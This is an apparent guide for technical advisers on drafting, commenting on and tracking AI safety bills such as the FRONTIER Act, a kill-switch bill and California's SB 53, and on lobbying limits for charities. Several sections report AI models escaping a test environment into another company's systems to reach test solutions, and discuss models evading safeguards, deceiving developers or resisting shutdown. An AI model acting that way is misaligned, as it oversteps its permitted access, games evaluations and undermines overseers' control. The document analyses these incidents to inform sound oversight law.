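The member's office decides the policy, with the adviser's help, and legislative counsel decide how to write it as law. Sending counsel finished legal text, as many advisers are tempted to do, can hide decisions that counsel need to see. For example, if an adviser writes "loss of control", counsel may assume that engineers have agreed on its meaning, while the adviser assumes that lawyers have. UK departments normally instruct parliamentary counsel in ordinary prose for much the same reason.

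A good instruction answers the questions listed in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's guide and adds real cases that should fall on each side of the line. For the reporting duty, it might read:

> **Purpose.** The government should learn quickly when a frontier model acts outside the limits its developer set, even if no harm follows.
>
> **Who.** The duty applies to all frontier developers, including for models they have not released.
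>
> **Trigger.** The model breaks into someone else's computer system on its own, gets around its developer's safeguards, or keeps running after someone tells it to stop.
>
> **Action.** The developer sends a short notice within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this happened, and a full report within 30 days.
>
> **Recipient.** The developer reports to the Under Secretary in every case, and also to the police if anyone is in immediate danger.
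>
> **Evidence.** The developer keeps its logs and a copy of the model for two years.
>
> **Penalty.** The penalty is the same as for the rest of section 4.
>
> **Included case.** The duty must cover the July breach of Hugging Face.
>
> **Excluded case.** The duty must not cover a coding assistant that opens the wrong file on its own user's computer.
>
> **Not yet decided.** Should an escape count if it never leaves the developer's test network?

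The last line is as useful as the others because counsel can draft around an open question they know about, or prepare two versions for the member to choose from. If the instruction leaves the question out, counsel may settle it by accident.

Counsel will also raise points that an engineer would miss. For example, section 5 of the FRONTIER Act exempts the outside verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Section 4 calls incident reports confidential but doesn't exempt them. Existing exemptions for trade secrets might protect much of what incident reports contain, but a lawyer would want to check before telling companies to describe their security failures in writing.

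When the draft comes back, the adviser should check it against the listed cases again and report any problem by saying which case the draft gets wrong. Telling counsel "This wouldn't cover the Hugging Face breach" is more useful than suggesting a substitute phrase, because counsel may see a better fix elsewhere in the bill.

### Two incidents as a test

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

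- **Weights:** unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or someone changing or stealing them
- **Harm:** harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- **Control:** "loss of control of such model"
- **Deception:** a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The definition clearly covers the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if the thief never uses them. It is much less clear whether the definition covers two incidents from the summer of 2026.

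In the first incident, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems, where they reached test solutions stored in a database. The second incident was the access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The location of this incident probably doesn't matter, because the duty falls on the developer and the definition does not say where an incident must happen.

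| Kind of incident | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, on the reported facts, because test solutions are not weights | No, unless the intruder also reached a frontier model's weights |
| Harm | No, because the damage was far too small | No, without mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Control | Unclear | Unclear, and depends on whether a person directed the model |
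| Deception | Depends on what the logs show | Depends on what the logs show |

The test for harm is very demanding. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack, which the definition of catastrophic risk explicitly mentions, but it caused far less damage than the test requires. Even copying the medical records of millions of Australians would probably not meet the test, which counts deaths, injuries and property damage but not loss of privacy.

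The deception test has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. That exception probably would not excuse OpenAI, whose evaluation was about hacking. But breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. A model might exploit a fault in the software without hiding what it was doing from its developer.

The Act doesn't define "loss of control". The German broadcaster DW wrote that OpenAI had lost control in the Hugging Face breach. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute instead described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit weaknesses but had not told them to do so at another company.

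Some of the surrounding text favours the broader reading. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the drafters evidently expected some incidents to occur before release. Section 9, on state laws, refers to loss of control "over a deployed model", but the definition has no such limit. The sponsors also seem to want the breach covered. Trahan cited it in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) as a model "escaping containment" and warned that it could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. But courts give a sponsor's statement to the press little weight, so the sponsors should state in the bill that it covers such breaches.

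The Medicare case shows that the phrase can also exclude incidents a member cares about. If a model entered the portal without being told to, the developer arguably lost control of it. If a criminal told the model to enter, the incident was misuse, because the model did what its user wanted. An agency might want reports of both, but a duty to report loss of control covers misuse only if the words are read more broadly than usual. The developer would also have no duty to report if its model fell below the compute threshold.

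### A redraft of "loss of control"

Drafters could borrow a definition from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which describes a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

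This wording would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach, because the models were in a structured test. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so OpenAI could not easily rely on that term once the models had escaped, but "other structured testing" has no such condition. The sponsors' copy is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so its drafters could not have tested the wording against it.

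A definition based on goals is also hard to apply. Logs record what a model did, and investigators can only infer what it was trying to achieve. A redraft could rely on actions instead:

> "Loss of control" means that a frontier model does any of the following when neither its frontier developer nor its user has directed it to:
>
> (A) gains access to a nonpublic computer system or account that belongs to another person;
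>
> (B) disables or evades a safeguard that its frontier developer uses to limit or monitor it; or
>
> (C) continues to operate after its frontier developer or user has ordered it to stop.
>
> The term includes conduct during a test, unless the conduct affects only systems set aside for the test.

This covers the Hugging Face breach whether or not the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, but it covers the Medicare case only if the model acted on its own.

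Paragraph (B) of the redraft could produce a flood of reports, because a coding agent that finds another way to run a blocked command has evaded a safeguard, even if the result is harmless. Drafters could fix this by keeping the 72-hour deadline for (A) and (C) and moving (B) events into the summaries of internal risk that large developers must already send the Under Secretary, normally every three months. Smaller developers would then not report (B) events at all.

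The exception for test systems also leaves some early warnings unreported. A model that escapes one part of a test network and stops at the next barrier may be about to do something worse. But if developers had to report every such escape within 72 hours, they would have a reason to run demanding tests less often.

A list can also become outdated. If a model persuaded an employee to copy a file for it, that would fit none of the three paragraphs unless the transfer evaded a safeguard. Changing "means" to "includes" would let the term cover new cases, but companies facing fines of $1 million a day would then have to guess what else it covers. With penalties this high, the closed list is probably better, provided that someone reviews it regularly.

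### "Catastrophic risk" and copied wording

The FRONTIER Act uses "catastrophic risk" to define one kind of reportable incident and to set the scope of safety frameworks, audits and emergency orders. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

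The numbers and most of the words match SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it. Copying lets a developer covered by both laws write one safety framework, and guidance on one law can help people read the other. Members can also say that the industry already operates under these terms. Copying offers little advantage in court so far, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and judges have had little time to interpret it.

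The danger comes when drafters copy most of a provision and change the rest. The incident definitions went through two rounds of this.

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights | Reportable only after death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No harm needed |
| Loss of control | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No harm needed |
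| Deceiving the developer | Reportable | Not included | Reportable |
| Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" either, but the phrase rarely matters there because the duty to report applies only if someone is injured. Federal drafters removed that condition with good reason, since a report made only after an injury comes too late to prevent it. Without the condition, whether a company has a duty to report depends entirely on the undefined phrase.

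SB 53's weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act's version adds cyber weapons but covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". If one company released an open model that could guide a beginner through making a toxin, every other developer could argue that such help is publicly available, so its own model poses no catastrophic risk by providing it. Another part of the bill's definition avoids this problem by excluding public information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", and the weapons clause needs the same wording.

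Another change narrows the $1 billion test. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act excludes lost equity value from its definition of property. If a cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and cut its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count under the federal bill. The exclusion is reasonable because share prices can fall for many reasons.

The "single incident" condition is harder to judge. It keeps the law focused on disasters and makes it easier to tell whether the harm reaches $1 billion, but it leaves out harm that accumulates. A model that ran 10,000 separate frauds costing $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, though no single fraud would come near the threshold. Either the developer or the government could argue that the frauds were one campaign and therefore one incident, depending on whom that helped. If the member wants to cover this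 kind of harm, the bill should define when related events count as one incident.

### Statute, rule, standard or verifier

Congress can write the details of a duty itself, leave them to an agency, refer to outside standards, or rely on licensed private bodies to judge. The FRONTIER Act does all four in different places.

The statute should state who has the duty, what triggers it and how large the penalty can be, because those provisions determine whom the government can punish. "Loss of control" is part of one such trigger. Section 3 lets the Under Secretary set the form of reports, and section 4 lets the agency demand extra information in them, but neither grants the power to define a critical safety incident. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would therefore decide for itself what "loss of control" means. Congress can define the phrase, as in the redraft above, or expressly tell the Under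 Secretary to do so.

Agency rules suit details that change often, such as the fields on a form. But rules take time to write, and the wording of the statute determines whether companies have any duty in the meantime. In House bills, "shall" puts a duty on the subject of the sentence. H.R. 9917 says that the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall by rule require" companies to maintain a shutdown capability. This puts the duty on the Secretary, so companies don't have to maintain that capability until the rule exists. The bill gives the Secretary 90 days to issue the rule, but agencies often miss such deadlines. A safer draft would put a basic duty on companies directly and let the agency refine it.

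A law that refers to outside standards can draw on specialists' work and keep up with practice. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices. An official could look these up in financial auditing, but AI safety has far fewer of them. When the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal hub for incident reports, it noted that there was no universally agreed definition of an AI safety incident and planned to borrow the OECD's definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard". The second term covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, so near misses would count. According to the summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill would have NIST run a voluntary reporting program that supports common definitions and technical standards. A later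 mandatory law could refer to those definitions and standards, but until then the companies with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary grants a license if the whole plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if new technology makes the methods obsolete. A verifier can probably change a test faster than an agency can change a rule. But verifiers may use different tests, and a developer has a reason to pick a lenient one because it chooses and pays its own verifier. The bill counters this with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a license. However, it also weakens the pressure on verifiers by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where willful misconduct causes death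 or serious physical injury.

The start date is another weakness. A very large developer does not have to hire a verifier until at least one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins. An adviser who knows the field can tell staff how many organisations could do this work today and who funds them.

### Whether anyone can see compliance

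A duty works only if someone outside the company can check whether the company has met it. An adviser can test this by asking what an inspector would look at, and when.

The FRONTIER Act's audit duty does fairly well. Every year a large developer must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. But the auditor can only check promises that are specific enough to break:

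> We regularly assess our models for dangerous cyber capabilities.

> Before releasing a model, we run our cyber evaluation on it with safeguards switched off. If the model completes more than two of the ten tasks, we do not release it until our head of security approves added safeguards in writing.

An auditor can check the second promise by asking for the test record and the signed approval. A company could pass almost any audit of the first, so writing vague promises makes audits easier to pass. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include named tests, pass marks and decision-makers. A very large developer's verifier must also judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill's measure of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could study the same evidence and disagree,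 because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a mass poisoning.

In the first year, the auditor may also have almost no record of compliance to examine, because the deadline for hiring an auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing a framework. Holding the first audit a year later would do little harm, though members may dislike the delay.

Compliance with H.R. 9917's shutdown duty is much harder to observe. The bill would require a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a system producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. Because that capability may never be used, a company could write a shutdown procedure, never test it, and appear to comply for years. The bill calls for an audit only after the Secretary has issued a shutdown order and the company has confirmed that it obeyed, which is too late to find a fault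 before the shutdown is needed.

A later clause makes this worse by excusing a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The drafters probably had paperwork errors in mind, but in a clause about shutdown equipment, a technical defect could be the failure of the switch itself.

An engineer would also want to know what the company can switch off. It can stop copies running on machines it controls. It can't stop a copy that a thief has taken, or one that a customer has downloaded. For systems the company does control, an observable version of the duty might read:

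> At least once every six months, a covered entity shall test its ability to stop inference of each covered technology, shall record the time taken, and shall submit the record to the Secretary within 14 days.

The agency could then set a maximum time by rule. A full shutdown might cut off hospitals or other customers that depend on the system, so the rule should allow a company to test part of its service at a time, even though this gives weaker proof. This would not resolve Thierer's broader objection that companies might treat a legal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and do nothing more. A regular drill gives some evidence that the switch works, but it can also encourage a company to prepare only for the drill.

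Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The text of H.R. 9917 and its publicity differ on when the power can be used. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill lets the Secretary act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include a death toll of at least ten and events that don't require casualties, such as a system resisting shutdown.

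The FRONTIER Act lets a different official, the Secretary of Commerce, act earlier, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to build the means of obeying such an order. It also makes its own procedure the "exclusive means" for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section, which H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security on those grounds could ask a court to declare the order unenforceable.

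## Commenting on a draft and following it through amendment

An adviser who finds a flaw in a bill still needs someone with control over the text to change it. Outsiders had seven weeks to influence the federal discussion draft of June 4, 2026 before Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. In an interview, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" and said she wanted to hear from researchers, among others.

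### Writing a comment that staff can use

An adviser who has found twenty flaws should put the two or three most important on the first page, judging them by how much harm each would do and who else could repair it. A court can work out what a law means despite a misnumbered paragraph, and an agency can correct a bad reporting form. But if a preemption clause in a federal law takes a power away from the states, normally only Congress can give it back, so a flaw in that clause belongs near the top. Wrong letters in cross-references can go in an annex.

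Each problem then needs the exact words, the version they come from, a case in which they do harm, and replacement text. Here is how an adviser might have written up the July bill's overbroad clause on state incident reports:

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, sponsors' copy of July 22) would stop states from adding duties to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". That covers any AI model, but the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. For example, a state might want the makers of AI software that checks prescriptions to report failures that put patients at risk. If a small company makes such software and has never trained a frontier model, the state could not require it to report, and the bill would not require it either. A comment on the draft could propose replacing "an AI model" with "a frontier model". As a fallback, it could propose keeping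 the words and adding state laws on health and product safety to the list of laws that section 9 preserves. The bill would still displace state reporting rules for frontier models, including California's.

The last line matters because the bill is a bargain between two parties. Obernolte wants a single national standard, and his staff will first check whether a comment would reopen that question. Someone who opposes all preemption can still send this comment, but should argue against preemption separately.

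The fallback is worse than the redline because the adviser has to guess which state laws need protecting. It is still useful if the sponsors have promised someone not to touch the main clause. Publishing the fallback tells the other side what the commenter would settle for, so some advisers will prefer to leave it out of the public comment and raise it on a call.

An adviser can also strengthen a comment by quoting the bill's sponsor. In June, Trahan defended preemption partly because it would expire after three years, which would force Congress to return to the subject. The July bill has no such expiry date, so an adviser could quote her reason to her staff and ask them to restore the date. The request would need careful wording because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal transparency and audit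 duties in the June draft would have expired too. Restoring the whole clause could therefore end the safety rules along with the preemption.

The best time to send all this is before staff return the draft to legislative counsel. The adviser should ask for that date at the start.

### Comments, calls, testimony and amendments

| Route | Who can use it | What it does well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
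| Public comment | Anyone | Puts a redline where every office can find it | Staff may not read past the first page |
| Call with staff | Anyone staff will talk to | Shows which words are still open | Leaves no public record |
| Testimony | Witnesses the committee invites | Lets members ask questions | The sponsors may already have settled the main terms |
| Markup amendment | Members of the committee | Gets a vote on exact words | Must fit the text in front of the committee |

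An adviser can use the same redline in a public comment, a call with the sponsors, hearing testimony and a committee amendment. On the call, the adviser can find out whether the sponsors object to the policy or only to the wording. A witness has about five minutes to speak but can attach the redline to a written statement, which becomes part of the hearing record. If the sponsors still refuse the change, a committee member can offer it as an amendment at markup.

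Shortly before a markup, House committees often replace the whole bill with a new text from the chair, called an amendment in the nature of a substitute. An amendment drafted to change page 14, line 6 of the earlier text may then refer to the wrong sentence. The adviser should get the substitute as soon as it appears, update the page and line numbers, and check that the problem the amendment was meant to fix still exists.

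### Comparing one version with the next

A document-comparison program will show every insertion and deletion if a sponsor has edited an existing text. It is much less useful when the sponsor has built a new bill from parts of an old one, as happened between June and July. An adviser then has to list the old provisions by hand and mark each as kept, changed, moved or removed.

Advisers can easily overlook provisions that have moved to another bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill, so the sponsors split it up by committee. A provision missing from the FRONTIER Act may therefore be in one of the other bills, and an adviser should check those before accusing the sponsors of dropping it.

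Commenters also tend to check an amended bill only for their own requests. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead compares who would run the system under each version. The June draft gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year and the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The only basis for that office is one line in the definitions, and it has no authorised funding or special hiring power, yet it would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The center's funding may have moved to another bill, but it would not pay for the Under Secretary's staff.

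### What groups asked for in the federal draft

Four organisations illustrate the range of requests. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, offered the most detailed analysis. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought the harm from its preemption would outweigh the good in the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit, called restricting what states can do "a generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado explained that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted the sponsors to keep the draft's structure and improve its details. In July, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, thanked the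 sponsors for adopting improvements and named one it still wanted.

| Request | Who made it | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt only state laws that match the new federal duties | LawAI | Mostly done, but with no expiry date |
| Leave states free to act | ARI | Refused, though the preemption is narrower |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers that break no law | LawAI | No whistleblower protection of any kind |
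| Say what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate | LawAI | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Let the compute threshold keep pace with the technology | Center for Data Innovation | An official may raise it but not lower it |
| Strengthen independent reviews | Center for Data Innovation | Mixed |
| Let government push companies to fix gaps early | Fathom | Not included |

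The preemption clause changed most between the June draft and the July bill. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its text. The draft might therefore have overridden a state child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock suggested replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects, and the July bill comes close to that. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the new clause as matching preemption to the functions the Act covers.

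The change improved the scope but made the timing worse. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed some of the revisions but objected that states would lose their powers at once while the market for independent verifiers took years to develop. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, which was preparing its own comments, identifies another gap in the bill, which does not make preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety information, for example as compelled speech, the states could still be barred from filling the gap.

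The June draft protected AI company employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock wanted it to cover reports of serious but legal dangers too, and wrote that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to make that change. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act had no whistleblower protection for these employees. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so could still lose their job for it. A favourable signal from staff is worth recording, but an adviser should not count a change as made until it appears in the text.

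Whether the changes strengthen audits depends on what "strengthen" means. Large developers would have one outside audit a year instead of two, though the very largest would also face continuous review. Their verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. If the verifier found poor safeguards but no imminent catastrophe, the government could do little, and Fathom wants that gap closed.

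The revisions did win support from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June preemption clause. The office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, publicised the group's praise in an announcement titled *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

### From introduction to December 2026

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science Committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and an original cosponsor, asked for a markup in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He was responding to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill's July text would arguably require a report after such an escape, but it imposes no separate duty to prevent one.

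A request like his gives an adviser a brief opportunity, because members want text within days of an incident and whoever already has a tested draft will have an advantage. The adviser would need to ask whether the member wants to require a particular barrier, such as a test network with no internet connection, or a result, such as no access to outside systems. The barrier is easier to inspect, but some tests need an internet connection.

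The markup was delayed. Saxena reported that by September 17, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and suggested that Congress could combine the pieces of the old draft for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won the House, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expected Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey to take over the committee in January.

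According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill at the start of December and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would broaden the duty to report incidents. It would also create disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

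For an adviser, this makes December a better time to comment than it seems. Trahan can change a new draft without a vote, and the committee staff who will handle it next year are still choosing their priorities. Advisers first need to sort their comments on the July text by whether the rewrite is likely to resolve them. Leaving stricter state laws in place would remove much of the objection to preemption, but a missing definition or a broken cross-reference could easily remain. Lau and colleagues also report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and gives advisers more offices to approach.

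### Whether a comment caused a change

A match in the table above between a request and a later text does not prove that the comment caused the change. The sponsors may have made the change for another reason, or decided on it before the comment arrived.

The Canary Institute's post contains an example of an amendment that closely matched a criticism but probably wasn't a response to it. Its author had complained that the June draft's revenue test would let a rich laboratory with nothing on sale train frontier models without having any duties under the bill. The July bill dropped that test for its basic duties, but the sponsors had almost certainly made the change before the complaint appeared. The complaint came out two days before the post, which describes the bill's introduction on July 23, so it cannot have appeared before July 21. The sponsors' copy of the bill is dated July 22.

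Bullock's analysis also came early enough to influence the sponsors. He refers to a Commerce Department order of June 12 as "last week's", so he wrote about a month before they finished the bill. His comment could have helped to narrow the preemption clause, but so could political opposition. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, opposed the draft, and leading House Democrats on AI said it could not be a basis for productive dialogue. Sponsors who needed Democratic votes had a reason to narrow the clause even without a legal analysis. The opposition and the legal analysis may also have worked together, with the unions giving the sponsors a reason to change the clause and the lawyers showing them how.

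The deadline for reporting incidents also fell from 15 days to 72 hours, but this change has too many possible causes to attribute it to one. New York and Illinois already used 72 hours. OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, the day before the date on the sponsors' copy, which left too little time for a redraft but enough to change one number.

Better evidence would be an unusual phrase, or even a mistake, that appears first in a comment and then in the bill. Emails showing that the text changed right after a call would also help, as would a staff member naming the comment that persuaded the office. Representative Scott Peters, another cosponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). His statement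 is decent evidence that comments as a whole had some effect, but it doesn't show whether any particular comment did. Experiments like Zelizer's, which briefed randomly chosen legislators, can measure an average effect but cannot explain a particular clause.

Vague requests are the hardest to trace. Almost any revision could count as strengthening independent reviews, whereas a request to let an official lower the compute threshold clearly failed. Comparing drafts also misses influence that doesn't appear as a change between them. Fathom promoted licensed verifiers before the June draft included them, so its largest effect, if it had one, came before there were drafts to compare. Drafts also don't show when an adviser has talked a sponsor out of adding a bad clause.

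An adviser should keep a dated log of what they asked for, who received the request, what staff replied and what the next version contained. The log can support a modest claim, such as "we asked for this on June 20 and the July bill includes it", but it rarely shows that the request caused the change.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's record is clearer in places because some of the people with power over the text explained their reasons. In August 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 1047, his frontier AI bill, after Anthropic sent a letter listing the changes it wanted. The amendments dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them. The letter, the later amendments and Wiener's statement are together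 strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anyone planning the next bill could use the message as comments from the governor, whose signature they would need.

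Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version in June. The report set out principles without endorsing any bill. These included more transparency from developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds not based on compute alone.

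Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly's committees, he amended it to add duties for developers and announced that the changes followed the group's recommendations.

| Principle in the expert report | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | Final SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers publish their safety protocols | Kept, in revised form |
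| Incident reporting | Reports go to the attorney general | Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Already in the bill | Kept |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Removed |
| Thresholds not based on compute alone | Compute only | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties |

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The timing and Wiener's announcement make it very likely that the report shaped the July amendments, but its specific contribution is less clear. SB 1047 had already required published safety protocols, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections, so Wiener did not get those ideas from the experts. He also had a political reason to credit them, because a governor would find it awkward to veto the advice of a panel he had asked for. The report may have mattered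 less for its technical content than for showing which parts of the old bill Newsom could accept.

The audit duty shows why an adviser has to follow a bill to the end. Someone who stopped reading in July would have recorded a success for outside evaluation, but the duty was gone from the bill by September. The published amendments show what changed, but not who asked for it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

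In the EU, technical advisers had a more direct role in writing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process, but independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. The chairs could write changes into the draft themselves instead of persuading a drafter to accept a redline, but they still needed a text that the Commission would approve and companies would sign.

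Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, researchers, rights holders and civil society groups, joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They worked in four groups and had only a few weeks to comment on each of the drafts published in November, December and March. The final code appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

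Access was unequal because the companies that build the models had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access, while most other participants had little more than written surveys and large online meetings. There was a practical case for the workshops, since the companies would have to carry out the measures and knew things about training that nobody else did, and a voluntary code would be useless if none of them signed it. But the companies also stood to gain from weaker measures, and people who were not at the workshops could not easily judge which of their technical objections were sound.

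One disputed revision shows why such a complaint is hard to settle from the drafts alone. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks that they could consider. Civil society groups objected, and anyone who suspected industry pressure could point to the workshops. The change also has a legal explanation, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate on a large scale. A full, dated record of what companies asked for in the workshops would help readers judge between the two explanations.

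## Lobbying rules, funding and independence

An adviser who sends a member's office corrected bill text is usually lobbying under US tax law, even if the correction is purely technical. Lobbying is legal, and the rules mostly limit how much a charity may spend on it and require people who do it regularly to register. But the tax and registration rules define lobbying differently, so an email can count against a charity's limit without counting towards registration.

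### How much a charity may spend

Many of the think tanks and nonprofits that advise on AI bills are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets their donors deduct gifts. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of a charity's work. By default, the IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including the money spent and the hours that staff and volunteers put in. The test has no numerical limit that a charity could plan around, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

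A charity can choose a numerical test instead, under section 501(h), by filing a form. The limits in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* depend on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes, which is roughly its whole budget apart from some fundraising costs. A charity that spends up to $500,000 may use 20 percent of that for lobbying, and the share then falls in steps. For spending between $1.5 million and $17 million, the limit is:

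> $225,000 + 5% × (spending − $1.5 million)

The lobbying limit stays at $1 million for charities that spend more than $17 million, so a charity that spends $50 million can use only 2 percent of that money for lobbying.

An AI policy charity that spends $3 million a year has a lobbying limit of $300,000, which is $225,000 plus 5 percent of $1.5 million. It may spend no more than a quarter of that limit, $75,000, on grass-roots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators.

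| Activity | Cost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research that is fair to both sides | $900,000 | No |
| Comments to agencies on proposed rules | $150,000 | No |
| Answers to committees' written requests | $40,000 | No |
| Redlines and calls for individual members' offices | $210,000 | Yes, as direct lobbying |
| Newsletter asking readers to write to Congress | $60,000 | Yes, as grass-roots lobbying |
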